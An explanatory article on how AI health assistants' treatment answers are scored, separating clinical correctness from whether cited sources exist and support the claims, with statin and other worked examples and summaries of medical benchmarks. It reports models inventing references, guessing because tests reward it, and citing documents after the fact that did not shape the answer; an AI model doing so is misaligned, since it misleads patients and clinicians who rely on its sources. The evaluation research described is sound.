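# Judging AI health assistants' treatment answers by cited evidence or by clinical correctness

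## The two things that can be judged in a treatment answer

AI health assistants are chatbots and search tools that use large language models to answer questions about symptoms, tests and treatments. When someone asks whether to start or stop a drug, the assistant gives advice and often lists sources for it. An evaluator can then judge both whether the advice is right and whether the sources support it. An assistant may give good advice but cite a study that doesn't exist, or it may quote a real study accurately and still give advice that would harm the person asking.

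Evaluators therefore have to decide whether clinical correctness or cited evidence should take priority. One view is that a correct answer with a bad citation is still correct, because the advice is what affects the patient's health. The opposing view is that an answer with false sources has failed even if its advice is correct, because readers often cannot tell good advice from bad and can check only the sources.

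Patients mostly put their questions to general chatbots. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Clinicians have their own tools, such as OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians. ChatGPT for Clinicians is free to verified American doctors, pharmacists and some nurses, and it searches millions of peer-reviewed sources and cites them in its answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The same article mentions a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 72% of US doctors used AI in their practice, up from 48% a year before.

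OpenAI gives consumers and clinicians different assurances. For the consumer feature, it lists the qualities that its physician-written grading criteria assess. The list includes accuracy, safety, completeness and telling people when to seek care, but not citations. For the clinicians' product, OpenAI measured clinical correctness and citations separately and reported on both. Doctors rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate across 6,924 test conversations. In a set of 355 examples, possibly overlapping with those conversations, the product was more likely than human doctors to cite the sources that three doctors had picked as correct.

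### Conclusion, claim and citation

A treatment answer has three parts. The conclusion tells the person what to do or believe about a treatment, such as to take one drug or not to stop another. A claim is one checkable statement within the answer, such as the size of a drug's benefit. A citation points from a claim to a source. A single conclusion may rest on several claims, each with its own citation or none. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models support clinical statements with quotations, treats any sentence with at least one checkable clinical claim as a unit to examine.

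A treatment answer's conclusion is clinically correct if it agrees with a stated reference standard for good care, such as an exam key, a guideline, a systematic review of the trials or the judgement of physicians. A claim in the answer is supported if the cited source exists and states the same thing. Neither property implies the other.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a person who has had a heart attack asks whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. The reference standard can be the 2026 American guideline on blood lipids. The copy in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) recommends that adults with established cardiovascular disease caused by this buildup start high-intensity statin therapy. This recommendation is in the guideline's strongest class and has its highest level of evidence. The correct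 conclusion is yes, assuming the person has no particular reason to avoid statins and is not on dialysis.

One assistant answers yes, and adds that statins cut major vascular events by about 22% for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol. These events are coronary deaths, non-fatal heart attacks, strokes and procedures to reopen or bypass the heart's arteries. The assistant cites the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010), *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol*, which pooled the individual records of about 170,000 people in 26 randomised trials. The 22% figure is right, with a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 24%. The reduction was 21% among participants who, like this person, already had coronary disease.

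Another assistant also answers yes, but cites a nonexistent trial, with a plausible name, in which statins cut such events by 60%. A person who follows this advice takes the same drug and gets the same benefit, but believes the benefit is much larger than it is. In the pooled analysis, each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL multiplies the risk by 0.78, so a 60% reduction would need a fall of about 3.7 mmol/L, the entire average starting level in the trials that compared a statin with no statin. The stronger statins can halve LDL cholesterol, which from that starting level would cut the risk by a little under 40%. Someone deciding whether to put up with a side effect would be weighing it against a larger benefit than any statin provides.

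A third assistant answers no. It cites Fellstrom, Jardine and colleagues (2009), *Rosuvastatin and Cardiovascular Events in Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis*, and reports their results correctly. They gave 2,776 people on dialysis either rosuvastatin or a placebo. The statin lowered LDL cholesterol by 43%, but cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes occurred at almost the same rate in both groups, 9.2 against 9.5 per 100 patient-years. However, the person asking is not on dialysis. In the two dialysis trials that the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration included, only about half of the cardiac deaths were definitely due to coronary disease, and those are the deaths a statin can be expected to prevent. The rosuvastatin trial is one of the 26 in the pooled analysis, so this "no" rests on a small and unrepresentative part of the data behind the well-founded "yes".

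The last assistant answers no and cites an invented study in which statins shortened life after a heart attack. Here both parts have failed.

| | The cited source exists and states the claim | The cited source does not exist, or does not state the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The conclusion is correct** | Correct and supported: "yes", with the pooled analysis of 26 trials | Correct but unsupported: "yes", with an invented trial and a 60% reduction |
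| **The conclusion is wrong** | Supported but wrong: "no", with an accurate report of the dialysis trial | Wrong and unsupported: "no", with an invented study |

A grader who looks only at the conclusion gives both answers in the top row the same mark. A grader who checks only whether sources exist and match the claims they are cited for gives both answers in the left-hand column the same mark, even though one of them could leave a heart patient without treatment.

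The two properties tend to go together, but not reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions with help from an assistant called CORA and judged whether its citations supported its answers. CORA was much more likely to be correct when at least one citation supported its answer. The physicians' own final answers were correct 87.7% of the time when most of the raters had found a supporting citation, compared with 65.5% when they had not. But CORA also gave wrong answers with citations that looked supportive, and physicians found those harder to resist. The link between support and correctness may be somewhat weaker than it appears here, because a doctor who already agrees with an answer may read its sources generously.

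### Answering from memory and answering from documents

A language model can give the right advice about statins and cite a trial that never took place. It can answer from what it learned in training, which adjusted its internal parameters to fit a very large body of writing, but it has no copy of that writing to consult. It writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence, by producing words that are likely to come next, so the reference can look plausible without being real.

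In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave plausible but wrong titles. Part of their explanation is statistical. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can know a birthday only if it appeared in the training text. For arbitrary facts like these, they show that a model fresh from the first stage of training should err at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from a more general bound, that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid.

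Many details in a reference are arbitrary, like a person's birthday. Knowing about statins, for example, doesn't help predict the volume number or coauthors of a paper on them.

The rest of the explanation is incentives. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Developers then tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models keep guessing.

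Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on medical references in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The share was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references.

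When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time but the author list only 51.7%, typically because the model got the first author right and made up the others. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that reconstructs references from partial memory. These rates may not apply to everyday use, because the prompts required a complete reference, which patients seldom request, and the newest model tested dates from May 2026.

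The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to read before or while it answers. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built for their test, a language model reads summaries of the sections in four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and selects those relevant to the question. The answering model receives the text of the selected sections and is instructed to give a section identifier and a short quotation from that section for every clinical claim. A simple program can then check whether the quoted words appear in that section.

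Retrieval makes invented citations less likely because the system has actual documents to cite, but a model that writes the citation itself can still invent one. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence returned invented citations. The study suggests that OpenEvidence may take its references from an existing search function instead of generating them with a language model. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which covered four cardiology topics, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all beyond the eleventh entry. The two studies' results probably differ largely because of which tools the researchers chose and how many references they requested.

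### Four questions to ask of a citation

Whether the citations are good is too broad a question for an evaluator. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, divide it into three: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Research on retrieval adds a fourth question, whether the model used the source.

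A search of a bibliographic index will usually show whether a cited source exists, but some cases are unclear. One model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with an identifier that belonged to a paper on orthodontics.

To check whether a source states the claim, a person or another model has to read it against the sentence that cites it. Small omissions matter. For example, "Statins cut vascular events by 22%" omits that the pooled analysis found this reduction for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL, so a fall of 2 mmol/L would bring the figure to about 40%. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions for AI agents, checks both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Its audit found that nearly all the cited identifiers were real, but many led to papers that did not support the claim.

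A source is adequate for a decision when it is strong, current and applicable enough for this patient's choice. Peng and Feng list study design, currency, population and institutional authority as the things to check. The dialysis trial was large, randomised and double-blind, but it is inadequate for the heart patient solely because it studied a different population. A newer trial would be inadequate for much the same reason. In August 2026 the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced the results of a trial of atorvastatin in older people who had no diagnosis of heart or vascular disease, diabetes or dementia. Those on the drug had 30% fewer major cardiovascular events, but their disability-free survival was not significantly better. An assistant could quote the survival result accurately as a reason for a heart attack survivor to refuse a statin. Only someone with clinical knowledge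 and the facts about the patient is likely to catch the mistake.

A model may cite a document it didn't use. It can answer from what it learned in training and then look for a retrieved document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual technical name for answering with retrieved documents.) In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany writes "Berlin" from its training and cites a retrieved page that contains the same answer. The citation is accurate, but the page did not affect the answer. They call a citation "faithful" only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected what the model wrote.

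The same doubt applies to the statin answer. The advice to take statins after a heart attack appears many times in any broad medical training data, so a model trained on it would very likely give that advice whatever the search returned. Its answer would look the same whether it had relied on the pooled analysis or found it afterwards, so checking the citation against the source cannot show which happened. An evaluator has to experiment on the model, for instance by changing the documents and seeing whether the answer changes.

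## How clinical correctness is scored

Evaluators commonly score clinical correctness against one of five reference standards: exam answer keys, clinical guidelines, systematic reviews, rubrics written by physicians, and physicians' ratings of harm. These standards sometimes conflict, so an answer can pass one and fail another.

### Exam keys

Until recently, most medical tests of language models were multiple-choice. MedQA, for example, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The evaluator compares the model's choice with the answer key, so the exam writers decide what is correct. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a 2023 model, scored 86.5% on MedQA, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that DR. INFO, the researchers' own company's assistant,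 scored 95.4% on licensing exam questions. Scores this high make it hard to tell models apart.

Unlike a person asking about their own treatment, an exam question supplies the relevant facts about the patient and a short list of options that includes the right one. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a sense of how much this matters, using 1,536 Chinese-language items that range from guideline knowledge to real-world laboratory scenarios. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on guideline knowledge, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on the real-world scenarios. In those scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for identifying the clinical information but only 0.160 for turning it into a recommendation.

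The answer key can also be wrong. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examine two sets of treatment questions, RxQA and TreatmentPC, whose answers come mostly from official drug labels. A label sets out the uses for which a company may market a drug, so it doesn't cover off-label use, which accounts for 30 to 80% of prescribing in some fields.

Kaul and Khurshid built a test question from a published case. A 28-year-old woman kept developing pancreatitis, and her doctors found a variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis. They gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid count "effective, with low certainty" as the right answer. But when they proposed "ineffective" as the correct answer, it passed both of RxQA's automated checks, in which Google's Gemini compares the question with the drug's label. Once they attached the case report, Gemini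 chose the right answer. It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, so the report had not simply biased it towards the drug. The wrong answer had passed because the checks relied on the label. One patient's recovery is weak evidence, though, and the pharmacists who also check RxQA's questions might have caught the error.

### Guidelines

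An evaluator can instead check whether an answer recommends what a clinical guideline recommends, as in the statin example. The panel of experts that a medical society or health agency convened to write the guideline then decides what counts as correct. Guidelines are useful for this because they are public and dated, and their panels have usually reviewed the evidence.

But there is often more than one guideline. American guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 mmHg or above, while European ones use 140/90. An assistant that says without qualification that someone with a reading of 135/85 has high blood pressure is therefore correct only under the American guidelines. Benchmarks have this problem too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of Chinese clinical cases, was created partly because HealthBench, OpenAI's main health benchmark, lacked China-specific guidelines.

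Guidelines also change. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended low-dose aspirin for people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease and no increased risk of bleeding. In 2022, it made this an individual decision for people aged 40 to 59 and recommended against starting aspirin for prevention at 60 or older. A model trained mostly on older text could repeat advice that used to be correct. Evaluators who score answers by their agreement with a guideline therefore have to state which guideline they used and its year.

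Clinical correctness is harder to score when the guideline wasn't written with the patient in mind. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with a failing heart, swollen feet and trouble keeping up with her pills. Diltiazem, one of her heart drugs, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which worked. Given the same case, OpenEvidence produced a plan it called guideline-directed, which raised the furosemide and added more drugs. Much of that plan would probably count as correct if it were scored against the heart failure guideline.

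Practising doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time, according to the large studies that Kaul and Khurshid cite. Agreement with a guideline and agreement with what good doctors do are therefore different measurements. This doesn't show that guidelines are wrong in the other 40 to 45% of cases, because some of the gap comes from outdated training or ignorance.

### Systematic reviews

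A systematic review is an assessment of what all the studies on a question show together. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, produces some of the most respected reviews. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) built the MedEvidence benchmark from 100 Cochrane reviews to test whether a model that reads the same studies as the reviewers reaches the same conclusion.

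Three annotators turned the reviews' findings into 284 questions, each about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model receives the full text of each study where it was freely available, and the abstract otherwise. It must pick one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The answer counts as correct only if it matches the reviewers' conclusion.

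Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models from 2025 and earlier. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. All the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and they tended not to choose it. One question compared daily Covid testing of pupils' contacts with ten days of isolation. The reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain, because many test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and the other models were also wrong. A prompt that told models to grade each study's quality didn't fix this, and lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points.

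DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't be sceptical of weak studies. The comparison is partly circular, though, because they counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 gave the reviewers' answer after reading that study alone. For a question with only one study, this is nearly the same as checking whether DeepSeek V3 got the question right. Accuracy also rose with the quality of the evidence, which supports their view better because the reviewers rated that quality.

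A review can establish that a drug lowers the rate of strokes, but it is a limited standard for treatment advice because whether a particular person should take the drug also depends on its harms and on what that person wants.

### Strong advice on thin evidence

Many reviewers and guideline panels, including Cochrane's, use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results or too few patients, and they can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

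The second judgement is the strength of the recommendation. A panel weighs benefits against harms and considers the certainty of the evidence, the costs and how patients tend to value the outcomes. A strong recommendation means nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means many would but a fair number wouldn't.

Adrenaline for anaphylaxis shows that a treatment answer can be clinically correct with little trial evidence to cite. Anaphylaxis is a sudden allergic reaction that can close the airways and collapse blood pressure within minutes. Guidelines firmly recommend injecting adrenaline into the thigh muscle at once, but in 2008 Cochrane reviewers found no randomised trials of adrenaline for anaphylaxis that met their criteria. The support for adrenaline comes from its known effects on airways and blood vessels, and from studies of deaths in which people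 often received it late or never. A placebo trial would mean withholding it from people who might die. GRADE's guidance allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence in life-threatening situations such as anaphylaxis.

An assistant that tells someone in anaphylaxis to use their auto-injector immediately is correct. If it adds that large randomised trials have proved this, the advice is still correct, but the claim about trials is false.

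The evidence on aspirin for people in their fifties is much better than the evidence on adrenaline, but the advice is much weaker because aspirin's benefit and harm are close in size. Large randomised trials have measured both its modest protection against heart attacks and the bleeding it causes. Two people with the same risks can reasonably choose differently if one of them fears a stomach bleed more than a heart attack. An answer key that contains only "take aspirin" would mark one of these choices as an error.

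### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric can handle some of this because physicians write it for one conversation. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, with contributions from 262 physicians in 60 countries. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called this "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

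Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score for one conversation is:

score = points from all criteria the answer meets ÷ total positive points available

Negative criteria describe faults, so an answer that "meets" one loses points. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician's haemophilia patient has a joint bleed, and the patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor. One criterion gives 10 points if the answer "instructs the user to call for help" within the first one or two sentences. Another takes away 10 if the answer never does. Mentioning fluids to support blood pressure earns 7 points, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. DR. INFO recommended fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help. On these four criteria it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. Its answer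 also included numbered references for its advice on fluids and clotting factor, but none of the four criteria concerned the references.

The overall HealthBench score is the average of the conversation scores, limited to between 0 and 1. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an independent implementation of the test, allows a single conversation to score below zero, but the code Ravichandran and colleagues print raises negative conversation scores to zero before averaging. If they calculated their results that way, DR. INFO's 0.68 on the hardest 1,000 conversations would be somewhat inflated relative to the 0.46 they quote for GPT-5.

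Only a third of HealthBench's criteria are about accuracy. Another 39% concern completeness, and the rest cover context, communication and following instructions. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the accuracy criteria as testing whether a response is "factually correct and consistent with current clinical knowledge", and whether it signals uncertainty where the evidence is unclear. An answer can meet that standard without citing anything. Physicians wrote the criteria case by case, so some may reward naming a source, but HealthBench has no separate score for it.

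*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) suggests that an answer's HealthBench score is a poor guide to how well its citations support it. The study graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on 3,611 HealthBench questions. The Overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and lost many of the rest by leaving things out. The correlation between this score and how well the cited pages supported what the Overviews said was only 0.06.

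In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran 250 of the HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o mini as the judge. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505, GPT-5.1 0.502, Gemini 3 Pro 0.443 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.415. OpenAI had originally reported 0.60 for o3, so the choice of judge and conversations can change a score by about as much as the gap between rival models. Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13 in OpenAI's own study. That score surely overstates how often they were wrong, because a short answer that leaves out much of what the rubric lists will score badly even if everything in it is true.

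HealthBench Professional, from 2026, covers 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts scores for length. OpenAI picked these from 15,079 candidates and over-represented ones that were difficult for its recent models, according to the abstract reproduced on Wizwand. In about a third, physicians were trying to make the model fail. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, The Decoder reports. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians scored 43.7, with unlimited time, web access and questions matched to their specialty. Because of how OpenAI chose the conversations, these scores are a better measure of performance on hard cases than of the share of everyday answers that are correct.

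*ClinConsensus* criticizes HealthBench for letting points earned on one criterion make up for points lost on another. An answer could recommend the wrong drug and recover much of its score through clear, thorough writing. ClinConsensus instead requires an answer to meet enough of its criteria together. *GAPS* (2025) objects that nothing formally links HealthBench's criteria or their weights to the strength of the medical evidence. It uses GRADE to generate its own criteria from guidelines. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) takes its reference answer from a systematic review instead of a single physician's view.

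Physicians writing rubrics may rely on guidelines anyway. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions in HealthBench Professional matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. A high score on that benchmark therefore largely reflects agreement with guidelines, if indirectly.

### When physicians disagree

For HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians, usually two per case, judge whether an answer met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

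Differences between individual physicians, such as how harshly or leniently they graded, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Most of the variation, 81.8%, was specific to the case, and nothing that Borgohain and Mariathas could measure explained it. They found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while questions on which medicine has no settled answer produced no more disagreement than others. An evaluator could therefore reduce disagreement slightly by supplying fuller patient details.

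Disagreement between physicians limits how precisely an LLM judge's accuracy can be measured. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 cases that asked whether an answer was factually accurate. The two physicians disagreed in 1,258 of them, or about a quarter, and GPT-4.1 and both physicians gave the same verdict in 66.2%. Even if all three were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, because there was no independent way to settle the other cases. Kaul and Khurshid would like benchmarks to use patient outcomes, preferably from randomised trials. That would help with questions about a treatment's average effect, but less with questions about one person's preferences.

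### Harm ratings

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that distinguishes wrong answers by how much they could harm a patient. They turned real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists into 100 cases in ten specialties, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). Scores from 4 to 6 mark actions on which the balance is unclear.

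In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue nivolumab, a cancer drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, and the judge found no errors in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was that a cautious second attempt was reasonable. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of a weaker response.

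The judge only has to match the actions in the model's answer to the physicians' list, which already includes a rating of how dangerous each action is. This is easier for a model than rating the danger itself. The judge agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.804 against 0.784 on a scale where 1 is perfect). By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which has a panel of models rate harm themselves, cites earlier work in which different models' absolute scores showed almost no agreement.

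The main score combines the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors count 8 times as much as mild ones. In the 2026 version of the study, the answers of 20 language models and four clinical search tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing had that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

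These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan. The judge was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved the recommendations, which would have removed many contested cases. This may partly explain why the physicians' ratings look unusually consistent, with 95.5% of ratings for clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions falling within a three-point range.

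The four clinical search tools, which retrieve medical literature before answering, had the lowest rates of severe error. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate the tools' citations, so the result can't show whether better evidence led to the safer advice.

### What a correctness score leaves out

Graders who score only the conclusion learn little about the reasoning behind it. Kaul and Khurshid discuss a treatment plan that OpenEvidence produced for a real patient at the Mayo Clinic. They do not dispute the plan, but they object that its reasoning relied on a cruder measure from a 2018 guideline instead of precise laboratory results, and did not indicate that newer sources might support different reasoning. The same reasoning could lead to the wrong plan for another patient.

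The scoring can also leave out the size of a benefit. In one of the Cochrane reviews behind MedEvidence, two doses of an oral cholera vaccine cut cases by 37% after one year in one analysis and by 80% after five years in another. Under MedEvidence's rules, the correct answer in both cases is "lower". Someone deciding whether a vaccine is worth getting would want to know which figure applied.

An answer's confidence is the easiest thing for scoring to miss. Polzak and colleagues gave the same label to a review that found a treatment "reduces" an outcome and one that found it "may reduce" it. They recorded the reviewers' certainty separately, but a model gets full marks whether it sounds sure or doubtful. A rubric can score confidence if it includes a criterion for expressing uncertainty. A multiple-choice question can too, if its options differ in certainty. The ivacaftor question offered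 "effective, with high certainty" and "effective, with low certainty" as separate options, so a model that chose the first would have been marked wrong even though it was right that the drug is effective.

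## How cited evidence is scored

Scoring the evidence in an answer takes more steps than scoring its conclusion. The evaluator splits the answer into claims, matches each claim to its citations, checks that the cited sources exist and judges whether they support the claims. Some evaluators then rate the sources themselves. These steps vary between studies, so the same answer can get quite different scores.

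### Splitting the answer and matching the citations

A sentence about treatment often makes several claims, and a source may back only some of them. SourceCheckup, the pipeline in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), therefore uses GPT-4 to break each answer into single statements. For example, one sentence gave the share of men and the share of women with a certain gene variant who develop disease from iron overload, and GPT-4 split it into two statements. A doctor checked 72 answers and found that all 330 statements GPT-4 had extracted were in the original answers, and that it had missed six others.

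Zhang and colleagues count each sentence as one claim in their test, so a sentence that contains four facts does not count as fully supported if the quoted evidence covers only three.

The next step is to match citations to statements. Some models put a citation after each sentence, while others list their links at the end. SourceCheckup avoids the matching by comparing every statement with every source in the answer, so three statements and two sources make six pairs. A statement passes if any source supports it. This is generous because it credits evidence that a reader would have to search for.

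Zhang and colleagues credit a citation only to the claim just before it. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put its citations at the end of the answer, and under this rule only 49.6% of its claims counted as cited. When they let a citation cover up to three preceding claims, the figure rose to 83.5%. Claude Opus 5 barely changed, going from 98.0% to 98.3%.

### Checking that the source exists

SourceCheckup requests each linked web page and counts the link as valid if it returns readable text. A dead link might be to an old page that has moved, so the researchers also looked for archived copies of a sample of dead links. They found copies for at most 6.5% of any model's links, which suggests that the models had invented most of the rest.

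For journal articles, a program can look up the identifier in an index such as PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical papers. This check is easy to run, but it shows only that the identifier belongs to a real paper. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 questions about rare nerve and muscle diseases and told it to cite a PubMed identifier for every claim. It produced 577 different identifiers. About 94% belonged to real papers and would have passed this check, but only 15% belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease.

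### Citation recall and precision

The evaluator then has to judge entailment, meaning whether the source, if true, makes the claim true. Recent studies mostly leave this to an LLM judge, which compares the claim with the source. SourceCheckup's judge marks a claim as supported or not, while the judge in *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

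Wang and colleagues turn these verdicts into two scores, following earlier work on search engines:

citation recall = claims that their citations, read together, fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support at least part of their claim ÷ all citations

Recall falls when an answer makes claims that its sources don't bear out. Precision falls when it pads them with irrelevant sources. Here is a count for an invented answer about statins, with four claims and seven citations:

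| Claim | Citations | Verdict | Counts towards recall | Counts towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins lower the risk of another heart attack | A guideline | Full support | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Guidelines recommend high-intensity statins after a heart attack, and these can halve LDL cholesterol | The guideline and a drug reference page | Each supports half, and together they support all of it | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
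| People take statins once a day, and the benefit begins within a month | The drug reference page | Supports only the first half | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Muscle aches on a statin usually have another cause | Three pages about diet | No support | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| **Total** | | | **2 of 4 (50%)** | **4 of 7 (57%)** |

Evaluators often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.50 × 0.57 ÷ (0.50 + 0.57), or about 0.53.

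SourceCheckup would score this answer higher. It would split the second and third claims into two statements each, making six in total, and the sources support four of them. The same answer therefore scores 67% for supported statements but 50% for recall.

SourceCheckup's main scores also don't penalise answers for including irrelevant links. Its developers acknowledge this, so they reported those links separately. In the 2024 tests, 4% of the working links from GPT-4 with web search supported nothing in the answer. For the four models without search, the share ranged from 44% to 68%.

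Wang and colleagues tested their scores on yes-or-no biomedical questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote each answer without citations, and a search program then attached PubMed articles to each statement. Recall was 79.7% and precision was 81.0%. With the same method, the much smaller Llama 3 8B had a recall of 60.9% and a precision of 53.9%. Because GPT-4o wrote its answers before the articles were attached, good recall and precision don't show that a model used its sources.

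### What SourceCheckup found

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and the sources sometimes contradicted the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

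A response fails this test if a single statement in it fails, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. In the 2024 version, which tested five older models, GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer, and its sources supported 69% of them. If the unsupported statements had been scattered at random, only about 10% of answers would have had full support. In fact, 54% did, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of the answers.

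GPT-4 gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of average length, they would account for around two-thirds of its unsupported statements. Many of the statements scored as unsupported therefore probably had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance, rather than a citation that failed to support them. GPT-4o's figures in the published version are similar enough that they may have partly the same explanation.

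The score also depended heavily on the source of the questions, which GPT-4 wrote from three kinds of web page. GPT-4 with search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, but around 30% of its answers to questions based on posts in Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, where people describe their own problems. The Reddit questions were more open-ended and often required drawing on several sources. They are also closer to what someone would type into a health assistant.

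To check the judge, which was also GPT-4, three doctors read 284 pairs of statements and sources from the 2024 tests. The judge agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one doctor's. The judge agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

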